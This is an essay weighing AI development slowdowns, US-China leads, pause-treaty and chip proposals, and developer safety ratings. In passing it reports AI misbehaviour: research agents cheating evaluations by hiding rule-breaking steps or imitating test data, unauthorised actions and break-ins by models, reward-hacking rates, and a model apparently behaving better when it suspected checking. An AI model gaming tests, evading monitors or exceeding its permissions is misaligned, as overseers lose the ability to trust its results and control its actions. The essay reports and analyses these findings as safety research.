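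They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to train the target model and wrote a description of it before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
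4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

If a model scored 60% before and 90% afterwards, the method achieved 75% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results from the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that produced no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model less capable.

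The agents improved all ten behaviours. The top method for each also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison between the agents and people was unequal. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours developing ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people then refine those methods. The agents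 cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it hid a step that broke the rules or made training data that imitated the tests. The monitors could look for these tricks because people had written down the rules and the goal in advance.

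In a larger trial that was closer to real development, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher to train an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the model nearly matched the released version's alignment scores, but only on the ten failures the team had chosen.

The main limit of the research is that a superintelligence might fail in a way that nobody has listed or knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

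In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers. This problem is closer to the one people would face with superintelligence, where they would be the weaker supervisor. But they may have no correct answers to compare the AI's work with, which would make it much harder to tell whether an agent had found a solution or only something that looked like one.

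### A month early or a month late

If AI can do alignment research, a month gained late in development may be worth more than one gained early. This is the idea behind Alexander's fallback plan and Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this idea, because today's agents can do useful safety research and are apparently still too weak to overpower anyone.

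But the experiment didn't compare an early month with a late one. To do that, somebody could repeat it with older and newer models acting as the researchers, and measure how much each improved the same target model. The result would still apply only to work with a clear score.

The work that agents can't do limits how much they help. If they do a fraction *f* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research can go at most

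1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

times as fast. If agents can do half of it, a late month is worth two early ones. If they can do nine-tenths, it is worth ten. Running more agents would not get past this limit, because researchers would still have to wait for people to do the rest.

Waiting until late in development to pause also has drawbacks. Westover warned that a developer that plans to stop at the last moment may stop too late. More capable models are also more tempting to steal, and a small jump in capability when the pause ends could make them dangerous. Faster AI research doesn't help with laws and treaties, which people have to start negotiating well before they are needed.

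On the other hand, a company can use its lead only once. If it slows down for three months now and its rivals catch up, it won't have those months later, when its models might be much more useful for research. This is a good reason for a company acting alone to wait before slowing down. It matters less under an international agreement in which everyone slows down, since nobody has to give up a lead.

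AI Futures doubts that a short delay would be enough at any stage. Lifland thinks the safety work needs many years even if AI helps with it, whereas Amodei hopes for one or two.

Part of their disagreement is about how much work remains and how much of it AI can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the problem needs ten years of research at the speed people work today. If AI agents can do half of it, the research will still take at least five years. To finish in two years, they would have to do at least four-fifths of it, and to finish in one, at least nine-tenths, probably including much of the work that people find hardest to check. Amodei's extra year or two could still reduce the risk without solving the whole problem, but it would leave more to luck than Lifland is willing to accept.

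## What happens when only some developers or countries slow down

A slowdown that covers only some developers can also change who leads. If the new leader is much less careful than the old one, the slowdown can raise the total risk.

### One company slows

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but its rivals carried on. Over the next seven weeks, according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models yet.

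The companies that called for a slower pace kept releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC.

So far, no company is publicly known to have delayed a model because a rival did. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed each company's own incidents. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus in late October. On 30 November it added that it would hold back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Rivals have had little time to respond to that.

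These dates show that rivals didn't slow down, but not that they narrowed the gap. Companies usually finish training a model well before they release it, so Google would probably have launched its models that autumn anyway. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI who say both have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. If so, outsiders can't tell from releases who is ahead.

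Whether a pause by one company raises the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous its rivals are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if it wins and 25% if a rival does, so the total risk is 21%. If a pause cuts its chance of winning to 30%, the total rises to 22%. To break even, the company must use the pause to lower its own 15% to about 11.7%. But if its models were already as dangerous as its rivals', losing first place would not raise the total risk, and any safety it gained during the pause would lower it.

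Nobody knows how much the risk differs between American companies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute logged in a set of tests in late July.

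A company that slows down may also fall less far behind than it expects. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier company might avoid some of those setbacks.

### How far ahead America is

If the United States slowed down alone, the length of its lead would limit how long it could do so without falling behind China.

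ChinaTalk starts from figures on the gap between American and Chinese models by Epoch AI, a research group that dates models by their public release. It adds two months to the gap because American companies often keep their best models in-house at first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of China's best. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, compares performance instead of time.

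| Date | What is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | 3 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Performance of top Chinese and American models (China Daily) | About 3% |
| Late 2026 | Public releases in both countries (Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk) | About 7 months |
| Late 2026 | The same, allowing for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |
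| Late 2026 | China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 months |
| Late 2026 | Open-weight models, after new limits on chips and copying (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months |

A 3% gap in scores can be consistent with a seven-month gap if scores on the chosen tests rise slowly. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

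Chinese models can also be good enough for ordinary work while lagging at the frontier. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes a test in which seven models each built an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Adequate quality at a lower price matters for sales, but the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models that do best on the hardest tasks.

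### One country slows

If China kept its present speed and the United States slowed to half speed, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months. By then, the frontier would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the United States slowed more sharply, it would lose the lead sooner and still delay the frontier by only seven months. After that, the frontier would advance at the speed of Chinese companies.

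If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they depend on American progress. One way they follow it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about half of it. If American companies held new models back from the public for an extra six months, their rivals would have nothing newer to copy during that time. This would help preserve the lead without slowing American research.

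Access to American chips matters as well. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* expects China to match Claude Mythos within months but argues that China could not keep up without American help. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases since the American government restricted chip rentals in Asia.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage over China is in computing power, which he estimates at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By the same reasoning, if the American company gave half its chips to safety, it would still do research about a third faster than a Chinese company that gave all its chips to research.

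That advantage would shrink if Chinese companies pooled their chips and American ones didn't, because four equal Chinese companies together would have slightly more computing power than one American company. The lead would also help little if spies could steal the models, so Parrack wants America to use some of the time gained to improve security.

We can't say with confidence how careful Chinese companies would be if China took the lead. Their habit of releasing models quickly is one reason for concern. Open weights are another, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

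### Amodei's case for keeping the lead

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down more. He therefore wants to widen the lead, mainly through controls on chip exports and distillation, so that democracies can slow down more without falling behind. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its policy writing, saying that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for using it.

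The first reply is that a lead makes nobody safer unless somebody uses it to improve safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks many Americans worry too much about China's other strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. America will never slow down if every new worry raises the lead it thinks it needs first.

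Others doubt that leading in AI means controlling it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should expect the United States to keep control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. If nobody could control it, the AI would win the race. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants to use the lead to work on alignment, but that works only if the lead is long enough to solve the problem.

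The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its results depend on how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and whether superintelligence is possible at all. Four situations can follow:

- Both countries pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
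- The leader pauses and the other country sprints to overtake it.

Amodei fears the last of these. In the model, it ends when the country that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Having fewer chips does not end it, though export restrictions could still lengthen the time in which America can slow down safely. That suggests America should share evidence of the danger with Beijing as well as restrict exports.

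### What the two governments want

Neither government has agreed to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported in September that President Trump opposes it because he doesn't want America to lose its lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. In the KU Leuven model, the more the winner stands to gain, the harder it is to find an agreement that suits both sides.

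China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls as fearmongering. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing has some reason to read it that way, since Amodei's plan includes tighter export controls.

The two governments have started to talk, though. At the end of September, they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. This is much less than an agreement to slow down, but incident reports could provide the evidence both governments would need to be persuaded to seek one.

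American voters may be more willing than their president to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

### All leading countries slow: a treaty on training

If every leading country slowed down together, none would have to give up its lead, but each would have to know that the others weren't cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty on this basis. They work at MIRI, and their plan would run as follows:

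1. The United States and China lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country.
2. They ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. Governments find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
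4. They ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
5. They use export controls and sanctions against anyone who builds it regardless, and stronger measures if those fail.
6. They lift the restrictions once alignment research has a record of success over several years and governments can control misuse.

The limit in the second step is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

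Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Governments would find hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Research is harder to check, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose that officials interview these people.

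They need the research ban because the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten, too few for inspectors to find. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner, and a new kind of AI might hardly need these chips at all.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have major drawbacks. People would go without useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspectors might leak secrets. A government could cheat through a secret project, or openly leave the treaty and use its chips to race ahead in AI. A country that refused to join could also keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would last perhaps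 a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### Chips that can't train new models

The researchers who proposed a ten-year halt on making training chips in October 2026 would change the hardware itself. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus, and members of the group set it out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Once the United States and China had agreed to it, it would work like this:

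1. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Some could have one approved model built into the hardware.
2. Governments register nearly all the old chips and check that nobody is training on them.
3. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones. A few might remain in scientific centres under international control.

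Governments could police chip factories because the factories depend on equipment that only a handful of suppliers can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine ships in 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time* adds that governments can trace a $400 million machine far more easily than a $40,000 chip.

Cheating with the old chips would be difficult on the necessary scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheater would have to hide that many chips or pretend for months that they were serving customers. Over a longer period, a country might build its own supply chain, though Fithian thinks this would be very hard to do in secret.

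A slowdown would mainly hurt people who want better models and companies that planned to sell them. People could still use existing AI, so the economic loss would be smaller than if governments switched it off. But new models might have found treatments that today's can't, and the case against a ten-year delay is stronger than the case against a one-year delay.

Like any limit on hardware alone, the plan is vulnerable to better algorithms. The group accepts that gains in training efficiency limit how long the pause can last, so governments might still need some limits on research.

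### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains why a pause on training can become less stable over time even if nobody cheats. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts a secret project, the less time it needs to finish. The agreement is safe only while other countries have enough time to notice and respond.

Suppose a secret project started at the beginning of a pause would need 24 months to gain a decisive lead, and that this time halves each year as computing power doubles. A project started one year into the pause would need 12 months, after two years six months, and after three years three months. If other governments needed six months to detect the project and respond, they could rely on the agreement for about two years, which is shorter than the five-year pause in AI Futures' plan.

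Inference-only chips would largely remove this problem, because the world's stock of training chips would shrink each year. Scher and colleagues would leave the old chips in place under monitoring. They acknowledge that if the chips were destroyed and the factories closed, a cheater could need a decade or more, but they think fewer governments would agree to that. The two plans could work well together, with inspections in the first years and a smaller stock of training chips later.

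### The dangers of enforcement

A government that can inspect every large computer and question every AI researcher could misuse those powers. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely. Tighter limits affect ordinary people more directly. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people would lose control of their own computers if phones and laptops one day needed chips that can't train AI.

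Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards.

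This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its makers. The reply is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since people would live under the controls for a long time to prevent a distant danger. Safeguards would also be hardest to maintain in countries that are already authoritarian, and China would co-lead this agreement. The inference-only plan needs less surveillance of researchers, though it still gives governments a say in which models people may run.

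A pause might also become permanent. Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that people who expected a sudden jump when the pause ended might keep extending it. Scher and colleagues would end the pause when safety conditions were met, which makes a permanent pause more likely than a fixed end date would. But a fixed date could end the pause before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

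The most immediate danger is war. If sanctions failed to stop a country's AI project, members of the coalition could use other means to disrupt it. That might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement therefore needs the major powers to join willingly.

### Which slowdowns pass the test

| Who slows down | It lowers the risk if |
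|---|---|
| One company, without losing its lead | It uses the time for safety |
| One company, by more than its lead | The next leader is about as careful, or copies its safety work |
| One country, without losing its lead | It protects its models from theft and uses the time for safety |
| One country, by more than its lead | The country that overtakes it is no more dangerous, or slows down too |
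| All leading countries, for a few years | Each can detect a secret project in time to respond |
| All leading countries, for a decade | Limits on chips and research hold, and governments don't abuse their powers |

Slowdowns that use up only part of a lead need the fewest assumptions, but on current estimates the United States would gain only months from one. Only an agreement could safely gain much more, and neither government wants one yet. For anyone who thinks it matters who builds superintelligence first, the claim that slowing down is always good fails mainly in the second and fourth rows. Someone who expects the same disaster from every builder has no reason to mind losing the lead, but would still have to show that the slowdown delays superintelligence.

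## Should safety ratings of developers change what counts as progress?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine AI companies for safety. In November the institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". He can consistently believe both, because a relative rating only compares the safety of a developer's conduct with that of other developers. Anthropic could rank first and still not meet an absolute standard, which is a level of safety that a developer must reach regardless of how the others do.

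People who expect frontier AI development to continue regardless often want the developer with the best safety rating to lead it, so they may count that developer's advances as progress. Whether they should depends on what the ratings measure and how one developer's advances change the total risk.

### The AI Safety Index

The ranking comes from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute produced it in four steps:

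1. Staff collected company documents, research, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent every company a survey. Five of the nine answered.
2. They sorted the evidence into six domains with 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release.
3. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each expert decided how much the indicators within a domain should count.
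4. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F nothing.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
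| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.65)** |

Three Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), also scored below Meta. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

The existential safety grades cover a company's plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above a D+. (One passage in the index gives the highest grade as C-, but the tables show no grade that high.) The graders found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. Those companies scored higher than the rest because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more, so their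 grades mainly reflect efforts to find a solution.

Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so Anthropic's openness can offset its weakness there. If existential safety made up half, the letter grades in the table would give Anthropic a C overall and OpenAI a C-. The two companies have the same grade for existential safety, so Anthropic's lead comes almost entirely from the other domains. Some of those cover things like watermarks on AI images and users' privacy, which are worth grading, but a company can improve on them without making extinction less likely.

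The institute also stopped collecting evidence before the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in July.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave each criterion a first score between 0% and 100%, and two others checked it. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally:

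- identifying risks
- deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it
- reducing risks
- governing the company's decisions

Within each group, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

The five highest scorers were Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The frameworks were particularly weak on preventing loss of control, where the median score was 6%. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026, which still included the promise to pause unilaterally.

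AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2025), who listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, looked for public information on whether they were taking them, and weighted each action by its importance. On planning for dangerous capabilities, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. No company got more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything since.

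When he launched the scorecard, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The same question applies to the other ratings, because nobody can convert 34%, or a C+, into a probability of catastrophe.

### How far disclosure stands in for safety

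All three raters rely mostly on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. Two of its six domains, information sharing and safety frameworks, largely measure what a company has published or signed. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark tests of the models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

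The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the indicators, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Relying on disclosure may also make Chinese companies look worse than they are. In China, regulators set many of the rules that American companies write for themselves, so Chinese companies have less reason to publish their own promises. The institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese law to help them account for this, but a legal duty to label AI content doesn't show whether a company has a plan for superintelligence.

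SaferAI's scores depend even more on documents, so a company that takes good precautions but writes little about them will score badly, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 as an example of a broken promise. xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

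Testing models directly avoids some of these problems. The start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that does so with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On one that measures reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result of any model.

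| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall | C+ | C | C |
| AI Safety Index, existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| SaferAI, published framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch, planning | 14% | 0% | 26% |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 62.8% |

The figures come from different dates, and the last row compares particular models, not whole companies. Even so, each of the three companies comes first in at least one row, so anyone who wants the "better-rated developer" to win must first choose which rating to use. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model that infers someone may be checking, as Mythos Preview seemed to in training, may behave better than usual.

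### Shifting a dollar and adding one

In an online discussion, someone asked how much good or harm each leading AI company did per dollar it spent. One commenter guessed that if an average company scored −100, in arbitrary units, Anthropic would score −75. The commenter thought Anthropic made things worse by adding to the competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone.

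They still show why the source of the money matters. If an investor moves a dollar from an average company to Anthropic, the world gains 25, but if the dollar would otherwise have gone into something harmless, such as housing, the world loses 75, even though Anthropic has the better rating in both cases.

Most investments do some of each. If a fraction *m* of the money would otherwise have gone to an average AI company, the effect of each dollar is

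100 × *m* − 75.

This is positive only if *m* is above three-quarters. If half the money would have gone to rivals, each dollar does a net harm of 25. By this formula, Jaan Tallinn's plan to displace careless money would do good only if more than three of every four dollars he invested kept a dollar out of an average company.

The same applies to engineers. If one leaves OpenAI for Anthropic and OpenAI hires a replacement from outside the field, the industry has grown by one engineer, so the move has done more than shift work from one company to the other.

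The commenter also saw a substantial chance, though less than half, that Anthropic was actually the worst of the companies, because its concern for safety might reassure people and prevent good regulation. Suppose Anthropic's true score has a 60% chance of being −75 and a 40% chance of being −150. The average is −105, so even moving a dollar to Anthropic from an average company would do slight harm.

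Someone who accepts Anthropic's account of itself would give it a positive score. If that score were +20, a new dollar there would help, and a dollar moved there from an average company would help much more. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic's score is above or below zero. The ratings can't settle that, because they measure conduct, and a developer's counterfactual effect also depends on how others react. None of the institute's 37 indicators measures how much a company speeds up its rivals, although some graders criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing.

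### When the safer developer pulls ahead

Suppose only two developers could build superintelligence first. If A does, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If B does, it is 20%. A starts with a 40% chance of being first, so the total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

If A works harder and raises its chance to 60%, the total falls to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

But A's push may make superintelligence arrive sooner, by any of the routes through which one developer speeds up others. If the shorter preparation adds 3 points to the risk from each developer, the total becomes

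0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 23% = 17%.

The safer developer is now more likely to win, but the world is in more danger than at the start.

In general, A's push helps only if the points it adds to both risks are fewer than

(rise in A's chance of being first) × (B's risk − A's risk).

Here the limit is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. If B were only one point riskier than A, the limit would be 0.2 points, and almost any loss of preparation would cancel the gain. A rating would therefore be most useful if it measured the size of that gap, but a ranking gives only the order. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's equal grades for existential safety are right, the gap between them may be small, and the case for helping Anthropic overtake xAI would then be stronger than the case for helping it overtake OpenAI.

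How much A could shorten everyone's preparation time before reaching the 2-point limit depends on the value of a month of preparation. Using the range of values considered earlier, it could be more than four years if a month is worth 0.04 points, or about six weeks if a month is worth 1.4 points.

A could also make B safer by setting an example, as in a race to the top. If B copied enough of A's practices to cut its risk from 23% to 18%, the total risk would be 15%, and A's push would have helped after all. But the gain would come from B's safer practices, which A might have been able to bring about without trying to get ahead.

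### What a ranking is good for

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it is reasonable to want the most careful developer to do it. Many people also have to choose among existing companies, and a ranking may help a hospital that needs an AI model avoid the worst of them. If enough customers and recruits choose by safety ranking, companies have a reason to improve. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes his tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety.

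Comparing developers also makes it harder for one to claim that a safety measure can't be done when another has committed to it. G42's framework sets up a formal committee to manage risk, NVIDIA's commits it to regular safety drills, and Microsoft's makes named senior executives responsible for risks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, compared with the median of 18%. But 24 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the leading five. Those companies may find it easier to make strict promises because, with weaker models, they are less likely to have to act on those promises.

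Ranking developers by safety doesn't require people to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Someone who would tolerate a 1% risk of catastrophe and someone who would tolerate none can both prefer a company that reports its accidents to one that hides them.

### How a ranking can mislead

The best developer may still fall below any reasonable standard. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards, including the European Union's code of practice for AI. Many companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable limits. Krueger helped grade the edition that ranked Anthropic first, yet in a comment published by the institute he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

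A relative standard can also weaken without anyone noticing. Some companies have written such standards into their policies. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Anthropic's old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capability level first.

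Suppose each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. If companies take turns using the full allowance, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases. Each release is only slightly riskier than the one before, and the order of the companies may never change.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed limits could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. The institute's graders nevertheless want promises to pause to be unconditional. Their position is easier to defend if a careful company's advance does little good, because the world then loses little when that company falls behind.

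Praise for a developer's safety can also make racing look responsible. One of the graders warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. A good rank might persuade an engineer who would otherwise never have worked on frontier AI to join the top company. The rating would then add to the race, even if it was meant only to help people choose between employers.

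Companies can game scores too. A company that copied its competitors' best paragraphs into its own framework would score 51% with SaferAI, one and a half times Anthropic's score, without changing anything it does. SaferAI gives companies credit for having a limit on dangerous capabilities, even if the limit is too high to stop a dangerous model. It also gives credit for outside audits, even if the company chooses an auditor without the necessary skill.

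California law now gives large developers some reason to keep their word, because they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. But at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. A company can also avoid the fine by promising less, so it matters more that ratings penalise vague language.

### Have ratings changed what companies do?

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether safety ratings change how developers behave. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Changes in developers' scores over time give mixed support to that finding.

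The longest record comes from a different rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that companies' average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The rise followed the first published scores, as we would expect if companies respond to ratings. The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers added new questions and companies in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, so a high score was possible, but most frontier developers were in the middle or near the bottom. Stanford (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact.

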